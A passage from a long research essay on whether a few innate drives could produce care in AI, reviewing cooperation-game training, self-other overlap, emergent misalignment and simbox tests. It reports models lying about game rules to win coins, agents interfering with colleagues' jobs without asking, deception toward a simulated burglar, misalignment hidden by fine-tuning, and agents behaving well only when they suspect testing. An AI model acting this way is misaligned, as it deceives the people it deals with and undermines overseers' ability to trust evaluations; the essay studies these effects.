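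The deontological model did better, hardly ever defecting against a cooperator in any of the games. It mostly defected after the opponent had defected. Its reward had been 0 for either move after a defection, so something other than the reward must explain the retaliation. The model may have picked it up from human writing, or it may be a side effect of the training.

A further test makes all of these results harder to interpret. When the researchers restored the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperate, the selfish model looked very moral and the morally trained models looked worse. The models had learned which label to choose and kept choosing it after its meaning changed. Something similar happened when the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table. Much of the apparent transfer to new games may therefore have occurred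 because cooperation always had the lower-numbered label and came first in the table.

Tennant and colleagues also gave the models a similar dilemma in ordinary words, with no points. The model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone. The models' choices were closer to random, although the selfish model still leaned towards defecting and the morally trained ones towards cooperating. The effect was weak, and this is the closest the study comes to testing care.

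### From numbers to conduct

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports much broader transfer. The researchers used explicit moral rewards to train a language model on games that consisted only of numbers, with no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games.

This worked only after training on repeated public goods games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, each token you put in returns half a token to you and one and a half to the other three combined. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not have the same effect, perhaps because a player can do well in those by copying its opponent's last move. The complexity of the games also had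 to suit the model.

A 35% reduction is a substantial effect for training on numbers, even as the best case. But a model can't learn from numbers which actions are harmful in an unrelated environment. That information must already have been in the model, and the games made the model more likely to act on it.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a model directly on moral dilemmas. They started with 680 dilemmas that had divided human annotators, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose an action in each by reasoning as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for each theory. They trained on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and tested on 50 others. A copy gained 3 points for choosing its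 theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also get up to 2 points for using words from a list associated with its theory.

The table shows how closely the copies followed each theory on the test dilemmas.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
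| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The scores make the changes look larger than they were. They are not the share of dilemmas on which a model agreed with a theory, but come from a formula that exaggerates differences:

$$\tilde s^{f}=\frac{\exp(s^{f}/\tau)}{\sum_{f'}\exp(s^{f'}/\tau)}$$

Here *s* is the model's agreement with theory *f*, and τ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences in agreement. With τ at 0.1, a model that agreed with utilitarians on 80% of dilemmas and with each of the other two theories on 45% would get a utilitarian score of 0.94. An and Du also reported each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours chance highs. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

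Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du attribute this to the model already favouring virtue ethics, possibly because of patterns in its pretraining text. That text also included a great deal about the other two theories, which would help explain how training on 119 dilemmas could turn a model into a fairly consistent utilitarian.

Researchers can change a model's behavior without training it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a ten-round public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. Some groups first played a series of simpler games. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' later prompts.

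The lessons lowered average earnings from 211.7 tokens per player, in groups with no earlier games, to 153.6 in groups that went through the full series, a drop of 27.4%. The series began with short Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defecting pays, and some players came to treat cooperation as hopeless. One justified defecting in the first round by citing the earlier games. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and think that a series beginning with more cooperative games might have worked better. The models' weights never changed, so the lessons can only have brought out tendencies the models already had.

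### Rewarding models for their own score

Reinforcement learning can undo the tendency to cooperate that a model brings from pretraining. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models to maximise their own scores in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models at first earned more than constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection.

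In one bargaining game, two players exchange messages and then each say how many coins they want. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine who values the coins more. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes lied about the rules to demand a larger share, such as by claiming that scissors beats rock. GPT-5 nano, which wasn't learning, accepted this.

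When Piche and colleagues rewarded models for the sum of both players' scores, the models cooperated with each other and earned the maximum, but defectors easily exploited them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes the same weakness in earlier studies of morally trained models.

Piche and colleagues got sturdier cooperation from a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected for the player. The size of this surprise is the move's "advantage", *A*. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

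$$A^{\text{own}}_t+\beta\gamma\,A^{\text{other}}_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{\text{own}}_k$$

where β sets the strength of the second term and γ makes distant rounds count for less. The sum measures how well the player has been doing in the game so far. If it is positive, training favours moves that are good for the other player, and if it is negative, training favours moves that are bad for the other player. The formula therefore works rather like a team reward in which *w* rises and falls with the player's own recent fortunes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it produced tit-for-tat. In the bargaining game, a second model trained to exploit the first ended up cooperating with it, because that earned more.

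This is an effective way to train a negotiator, but it puts the other player's payoff back into the training signal.

Models also differ before any such training. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o1-mini increasingly defected as play went on, while Llama-3.3-70B became more cooperative. Both patterns largely persisted when the experimenters changed the multiplier, the players' starting money and the cost of punishment. A small reward that seems to create cooperation in one model may therefore fail to do so in another that behaved differently before training.

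### Groups that fail without greed

A group of agents can also do badly when none of them is grabbing resources. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), AI agents served several people who shared a resource. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had a separate agent that could message the others. The separate agents generally did worse.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. But the agents in these teams never stopped or shrank a colleague's job without agreement. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

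In another setting, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking, and one user had made a special request, such as only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases, the agent committed to the order before it had seen the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without this change.

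These agents represented people with competing wishes, so conflicts of interest played some part. But failing to act and leaving messages unread look nothing like selfishness, and better procedures fixed much of the problem. Agents from OpenAI's GPT family and Alibaba's Qwen family often interfered with colleagues' jobs without asking, and group scores were usually higher in the episodes where they did. A researcher who used group scores to judge the agents' regard for each other would therefore have ranked the agents that interfered more above the others.

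### Treating others like oneself

One proposed mechanism has been tried in both small agents and language models. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from findings that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain activity in response to their own distress and other people's. They train a network to process itself and others more alike, by reducing

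$$L=\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}}\rVert^2$$

where the two *A*s are lists of *d* numbers that record the network's internal activity in response to an input about itself and a matching input about someone else. The rule is short and contains nobody's payoff, which makes it interesting for the compact value generator hypothesis.

In the language model experiment's scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob, and both want to steal the same expensive object. The object is in one of two rooms, only the model knows which, and Bob asks. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. For training, the researchers used pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model wants to steal an object and recommends a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model recommends a room to him. The table shows how often three models deceived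 Bob.

| Model | Before | Told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

In a new treasure-hunt scenario, deception fell from about 100% to 0% in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. After training, all three models still nearly always identified where Bob believed an object to be when he had seen it somewhere else, so the training hadn't simply made them confuse him with themselves.

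The drop in deception is impressive, but it doesn't require any concern for Bob. A model that handles Bob's question as it would handle its own will send him to the room with the expensive object, because it would send itself there. A better test would give Bob different needs from the model's. If the model preferred a food that made Bob ill, treating him like itself would harm him, and a model that cared about him would have to notice that his needs were different.

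The experiment with small agents has a similar problem. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't know, follows the blue one. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one into a trap at the false landmark. They then added overlap training without changing the reward, and the blue agent came to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. Byrnes's argument against empathy by default might lead one to expect a worse result, since the agent still had an incentive to tell the two cases apart. In his terms, the overlap lasted because the training kept enforcing it.

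But here the "self" input was a scene with the red agent out of view, and the "other" input was the same scene with the red agent nearby. An agent whose network responds identically to both is ignoring the red agent. It would head straight for the goal, as it would alone, and the red agent would follow it there safely. The training may therefore have made the agent honest by making it ignore the red agent, although a second term in the loss worked against this by keeping the agent's movements close to its old ones.

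### Selecting a disposition or generating one

The main objection to using language models as evidence for the hypothesis is that they have already been trained on text about what people value. A small reward may only *select* a disposition that the model learned from human text. To support the hypothesis, a study would have to show that drives help *generate* care in a learner that didn't already have it fully formed.

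A rough calculation shows how little the Prisoner's Dilemma could have taught Gemma2-2b-it. The deontological reward had three possible values: −3, 0 and a penalty of −6 for an answer that wasn't a legal move. Over 5,000 moves, it could convey at most

$$5{,}000\times\log_2 3\approx 7{,}900\ \text{bits}$$

which is about one kilobyte, or a long paragraph of text. Adding the opponent's moves still gives less than two kilobytes. If such a model went on to treat people kindly in hundreds of different situations, nearly all the detail of what kindness involves would have to come from somewhere else.

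Research on bad behaviour supports the objection. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) build on this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the same effect in models trained on bad advice about a single topic. Insecure code contains no instructions for being cruel, so the model must have learned how to be cruel before it was fine-tuned.

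The model's inferences about itself seem to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. On one account, the model infers from the training examples what sort of character would write them, and then acts like that character everywhere.

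The same paper contains the most direct test of whether the disposition existed before fine-tuning. Its researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The bad character was therefore already available in the model, and the narrow training made use of it.

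Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such characters. They used the features that controlled misalignment to guide the search, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. Training a model on stories about villains seems to matter less than training it to answer as one. The same may be true of kindness, in which case fine-tuning contributes something real even if it only selects among characters the model has already learned.

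Selection may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to portray different characters. Evidence about malice also doesn't prove that cooperation works the same way. Still, the parallel with *Pedagogical Games* is close, because in both cases narrow training with no explicit moral content changed how a model behaved in unrelated settings.

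### Children also learn from culture

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that children also grow up surrounded by other people's values. They hear about honesty and revenge, and watch adults share and cheat. If Millidge is right that people take most of their values from culture, innate drives may serve to make some of what a child encounters attractive and the rest unattractive. Human values would then develop by selection, and a short reward that reliably picked kindness out of human writing would do what our drives do.

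Training on human text is not enough reason to dismiss the language model experiments. Human text contains bad behaviour as well as good, and Piche and colleagues' models became greedy when their reward favoured greed, so the reward does affect how the models behave.

A child's drives are active from birth, while the child is still forming its ideas of other people. Gemma2-2b-it received its game reward only after it had learned from a large amount of text and its makers had tuned it to follow instructions. By then, other people had already shaped much of its character. We might learn from its cooperation how easily an established character can shift, but very little about how one forms.

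If the reply is right that culture supplies the content and the drives choose from it, then the "suitable world" in the hypothesis includes a culture that already contains care. An engineer can provide that culture with human text. Experiments that used it would give a useful result, but they couldn't explain how care first got into the culture.

### Controls that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate selecting from generating by changing what the model knows, what the reward teaches, or which internal directions are available during training.

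| Control | If the reward selects | If the reward generates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the original model to act as a caring person, without training it | It does about as well as the trained model | The trained model does better in new situations |
| Block the model's existing "kind character" directions during game training | Broad kindness doesn't appear | Kindness still develops |
| Reward an invented norm that human writing doesn't contain | The model learns it in the game, but it spreads little | It spreads about as widely as kindness |
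| Repeat the training on a model whose pretraining text contained almost nothing about caring | Little or no transfer | Transfer survives |

Tennant and colleagues tried something like the first control by telling the original model to follow one of the two moral theories. The comparison failed because the original model couldn't reliably give a legal answer in the required format. A fair comparison would first train the model to answer in that format, with no reward for either move.

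The second control would apply the persona subspace study's method to good conduct. Researchers would identify the directions before training, from descriptions of kind and unkind characters, and check that the model still understood the game after they removed them. Without that check, a lack of kindness might only mean that the removal had damaged the model.

For the third, the norm might be "choose the action that leaves both players with an even number of points". This norm would need to be about as easy to learn as a cooperative one. If kindness spread from the game to unrelated conversations and the even-number rule did not, the most likely reason would be that the model already had a kind character available, but not one that follows the even-number rule.

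The tests after training should include situations that resemble the game as well as some that don't. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further, harmless fine-tuning hid a model's misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training. A model trained on a game could likewise seem kind in ordinary conversation but act ruthlessly when a prompt contains a table of payoffs.

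The fourth control tests the hypothesis most directly and is the hardest to run. Care turns up throughout human writing, in recipes for invalids as well as in novels, so filtering it out of the training text would remove much of what a model needs to understand people. If the filtered model failed to become kind, researchers would have to check whether it could still predict what hurts someone, because a model that can't tell when a person is suffering can't care about it, whatever its reward.

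## How far small agents are from the conditions the hypothesis requires

Agents trained from scratch have no human text to copy from, but they are tiny. The compact value generator hypothesis is about a capable learner in a suitable world. Food-sharing that appears in a five-cell row may not last once the learner and its world grow.

The table compares two of the agents that Yoshida and Man trained with a person.

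| | Food-sharing agent | Field agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | about 2,200 | about 34,000 | about 100 trillion |
| Experience | 25,000 steps | 20 million steps | 380 million waking seconds by age 18 |
| Numbers received at each step | 1 or 2 | 9 or 10 | about 2 million a second from the eyes alone |
| Social partners | 1 | 1 | perhaps 150 |
| Actions open to the partner | none | the same 7 as the agent | roughly the same as the person's |

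The connection counts follow from the sizes of the layers. Most of each network is a memory layer, and such a layer with *h* units and *h* inputs has

$$4\,(2h^2+h)$$

adjustable numbers. That makes 2,112 for the food-sharing agent's 16 units and 33,024 for the field agent's 64, and the other layers add a few more. The figure for the brain comes from Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, who puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at about 10¹⁴. The waking seconds assume 16 hours a day. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and 150 is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's much-disputed estimate of how many relationships people can keep up.

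### A step is much less than a second

An 18-year-old has lived through only 19 times as many waking seconds as the field agent had steps, or 190 times as many moments if people take in ten distinct moments a second. The gap in input is much larger. Each second, the person receives about 200,000 times as many numbers as the field agent receives in a step.

The field agent also receives numbers already sorted into positions, energy and whether an agent can move. The food-sharing world is even simpler, with only four combinations of hungry and fed. However long it runs, it cannot produce a situation like that of a child at breakfast who sees her brother sulking, guesses that it is because she got the bigger pancake, and wonders whether their father noticed.

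Researchers can already provide plenty of experience. Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience, at 300 word-pieces a minute. A long life among other agents is harder to provide. Episodes in the food-sharing world lasted at most 2,000 steps, or 33 minutes at one second per step. In the field environment, Yoshida and Man trained both agents as one network with shared experience, so each agent's only companion was a copy of itself.

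### Which way the gaps cut

The food-sharing agent has no way to represent boredom or pain. A larger network could form a general idea of what its partner needs, which might turn a habit of passing food into something more like care. The essay *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate one another to behave normally in company, and that fulfilling other people's preferences often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If AI systems work similarly, those that simulate people better would also care about them more, so progress in capability would also be progress in alignment.

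A larger network might also find easier ways to satisfy the same drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suspects that an AI would learn to come across as honest more easily than it would learn to be honest. People react to how you come across, so a learner that predicts their reactions would pick this up. The small agents provide almost no evidence about which effect would be stronger, because an agent that can only EAT or PASS has no way to deceive its partner or hide its partner's hunger.

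Longer experience can also do harm as well as good. Byrnes points out that if a learner goes on learning indefinitely from signals about what is good or honest, something like a new technology will eventually make the signals differ from what its designers meant, and it will follow the signals. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing and the old lessons may lose their meaning. Someone who had learned never to open other people's letters, and then stopped learning about privacy, might see nothing wrong with reading their email. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continued learning, because people already live with its risks. An agent that spends twenty million steps in an unchanging field doesn't face this problem.

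Adding partners raises the question of which ones an agent will care about. Byrnes thinks people's innate detectors for other people reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria, but that the cases in between vary, with some people caring about flies. An AI with similar drives might not care about some humans, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't make either mistake, because the only other agent was the one their reward referred to.

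More partners would also make helping easier to explain by self-interest. A generous person in a village gains a reputation and can choose better friends, and selfish agents might learn to share for the same reason. Agents in a crowded gridworld could therefore share food much more than agents in a five-cell row, but we would learn less about why they share.

### When nobody can hit back

The Possessor in the food-sharing world already decides whether its Partner lives or dies. But it has little to gain from abusing that power, since the worst it can do is eat food it doesn't need. A superintelligent AI could gain a great deal by ignoring human wishes, and it could also change what people believe and want. Agents in these worlds have no similar opportunities, and a bigger network wouldn't create them.

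Human kindness developed mostly among rough equals. Even the strongest person in a band of hunter-gatherers had to sleep, and a few angry neighbours could overpower him. Suppose that telling a lie would gain you *g*, that you would lose *L* if someone caught you, and that the chance of this is *p*. Suppose also that lying costs you *c* in pride whether or not anyone finds out. You do better by being honest when

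$$c+pL>g$$

With *g* at 1, *L* at 20 and no pride (*c* at 0), honesty is the better choice as long as the chance of getting caught is above 5%. A powerful enough liar can push the chance below that. If *c* is 1.5, an agent stays honest even when it can't be caught.

Byrnes writes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, both representing his own views, about whether anything like *c* would survive in a superintelligence. The pessimist points out that even Byrnes, who is unusually scrupulous about honesty, resists the temptation to lie by picturing someone catching him and feeling ashamed. Picturing this would not restrain an AI that was sure of getting away with the lie. The pessimist adds that pride has to be renewed by real encounters with others, and that people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. On this view, *c* itself shrinks if *p* stays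 at zero for long enough.

The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about someone catching him in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public when he knows they will think less of him. So he seems to care more about seeing himself as honest and correct than about getting caught. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if human pride does need regular reinforcement, engineers might be able to build an AI whose pride doesn't. The pessimist doubts this, because if an AI stopped learning from people's reactions, what it had learned would become outdated.

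The pessimist and the optimist also argue about a slower kind of failure. An AI might want people to feel good and also want to respect their norms. The pessimist fears that it would gradually and unintentionally shift those norms until nobody objected to a life of drugged bliss. The optimist replies that an AI proud of respecting people could notice this pattern and oppose it, since it would be at least as good as anyone else at looking ahead.

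Byrnes thinks that whether virtue survives extreme power depends on where a person's pride in being virtuous comes from. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs, or he may love wine, come to admire others who love it, and end up proud of being like them. An AI that learned honesty in the first way, from a supervisor's approval, might end up wanting only the approval and lie to get it. Byrnes prefers the second way. He would give the AI a strong dislike of being confused, and hopes this would grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He admits the plan is so convoluted that nobody would propose it without having met a human being.

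This plan still has only a few drives, but the result depends on a social drive, Approval Reward, interacting with a nonsocial one.

Lee is weak evidence because this is a single favourable example and, as Byrnes says, Lee's power was not absolute. Parents are a better example. A newborn can't retaliate or complain to anybody, yet most parents treat theirs well, so care can survive an extreme imbalance of power in at least one relationship. But relatives and neighbours watch parents, the imbalance disappears within 20 years, and evolution specifically favoured people who looked after their own young. People have treated slaves, prisoners and farm animals much worse.

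### Raising agents in a sealed world

Cannell proposes to test altruism directly by raising capable agents inside rich simulations he calls "simboxes". He would begin with simple worlds, such as a text adventure run by a language model, then move to something like Minecraft, and eventually build worlds that seem completely real to their inhabitants.

The agents would start out selfish, motivated by curiosity and by empowerment, a drive to keep their options open. As they learned to predict other agents, the designers would connect those predictions to the agents' own motives, so that by adulthood they cared about what others wanted. The agents might learn too little if they became altruistic too early, but if the change came too late, they might already be powerful and selfish.

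Panels of human judges would rate how the agents treated one another. The agents would never know about the ratings, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to please the judges. Cannell would also set the worlds in a low-technology past, with magic in place of advanced technology, so that the agents wouldn't know about computers or simulations.

In the final test, one agent wins absolute power. It can either rule forever while the others stay dead, or die to bring them all back to life and give them power permanently. As a further check, the designers could show the losers several finished worlds and let them choose which one to be resurrected in.

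This is a much better test than counting meals, because the winner has a great deal to gain and believes that nobody can punish it. But many kind people would not die to save strangers, so an agent that chose to live might still care about others as much as an ordinary person does. A choice between ruling the others and living among them as an equal would better test what most people want to know about a powerful AI.

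Religion could also spoil the test. If the agents came to believe that a god would reward them after death, they might act generously for selfish reasons. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions don't promise rewards for altruism. He observes that human societies have repeatedly invented divine judgement, but he takes some hope from Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

The computing requirements are large but not absurd. Cannell estimates that early human-level agents would need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics chips, which could run about as many agents at once if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. A hundred copies of one agent, each in its own world, could learn almost 100 times as fast by pooling what they learned. That would cut an 18-year childhood to about nine weeks. But this sharing would also make agents in the same world much alike, and concern for a near-copy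 of yourself is weaker evidence of care than concern for a stranger. Cannell warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind.

A successful simbox might not support the compact value generator hypothesis either. To solve the grounding problem, Cannell suggests training some agents first, finding the part of their networks that represents what others want, and building it into the next generation. Even if this worked very well, the designers would be giving the agents a piece of trained network, which could take far more space to write down than a list of drives.

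### Would good behaviour carry over?

Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants people to start building the tools now. But he worries that keeping the agents ignorant of computers, which makes it harder for them to escape, also makes their world less like ours. The same training procedure might then produce a kind AI inside the simulation and a dangerous one outside it.

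Cannell answers that people born in 0 AD and 2000 AD differ little in how well their values align with other people's, despite the changes in between. He argues that any method worth using should be at least as robust as the human brain. He adds that the simulated worlds could include stand-ins for modern technology if necessary.

The comparison is fair because much the same genome built the brains in both periods, just as the same code would build the AI inside and outside the simulation. But Romans who loved their children also went to watch people die in the arena. Similar drives produced care in both periods but did not determine who received it. Most children in both periods also did not grow up with power over everyone they met.

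Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how much theory the tests need. Byrnes would like strong theoretical reasons to expect a design to work, with simulations as a check. Cannell thinks engineers usually have to settle for trying things out, as they did with deep learning. Byrnes replies that Cannell's plan contains more theory than Cannell acknowledges, and that testers need theory to know which failures to look for. He considers learning about computation a particularly dangerous change for an AI, and risky to try even in a simulation.

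A calculation shows why he wants more than a good record. If an agent design passes the final test in 300 independent worlds without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1% of worlds of that kind:

$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05$$

The calculation assumes that the next world comes from the same source as the first 300. It provides no bound for the real world unless there is reason to think the differences don't matter to the agent.

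The agent that wins in a simbox also has less power than it thinks, because the researchers can switch off its world. The test works only on agents that don't suspect this. An agent clever enough to suspect it might behave well for that reason, and the behaviour of such agents with real power matters most.

### Does cooperation grow with ability?

Cannell hopes that many tests on systems of different sizes would reveal "alignment scaling theories", which could predict how a larger system will behave. Language models allow a rough check on whether cooperation varies with ability in any regular way.

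*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with related models that reason at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
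| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same with extended thinking | 96 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though only slightly in Claude. It also did so within a single model, GPT-4o, which contributed 96% of the time in a one-shot public goods game when it answered directly and 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. Defecting earns more in both games, so reasoning may simply have helped the models find the better move. But when the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, against 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o models.

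More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort in a public goods game where players could pay to punish or reward each other.

| Effort | Average contribution, out of 20 | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
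| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

Average contributions rose with effort, but at high effort the group split into generous players and free riders and earned less. Someone who looked only at average contributions would conclude that thinking harder makes the model more cooperative.

In the largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, released up to early 2026, on 38 games. The models were similarly skilled at coordinating and thinking ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

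Some companies' larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50% to 39% and then to 6% in OpenAI's "Mini" models, but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's "Flash" models. Predicting either company's trend from the other's would have given a badly wrong answer.

The wording of a task can matter more than any of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round game. In Affonso's ten-round games, the same model cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, including the first, before its opponent had acted.

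Affonso's games also contain a small version of the power problem, because nobody can punish a player for defecting in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but grants that it may just not tend to work out what the last round implies.

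Gemini 3 Pro's nine rounds of steady cooperation would not have predicted what it did in the tenth. A trend across network sizes could mislead in the same way if larger agents reach a point where they can hide their partner's face, or realise that nobody can stop them. The trend would also have to be extended far beyond the data. The networks in Yoshida and Man's three worlds had about 2,200, 8,800 and 34,000 connections, so the largest was about 15 times the size of the smallest, while the brain has more than a billion times as many connections as the largest. Nor do those three networks show a trend with size, because the world changed along with the network.

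A proper series of experiments would keep the drive and the world the same while increasing the size of the network, and would give every agent the same opportunities to cheat. If larger agents helped less, the series would provide an early warning using few resources. If they helped more, it would be reasonable to expect the next size up to help as well. That expectation would be much weaker for an agent able to overpower its testers, since no agent in the series would have been in that position.
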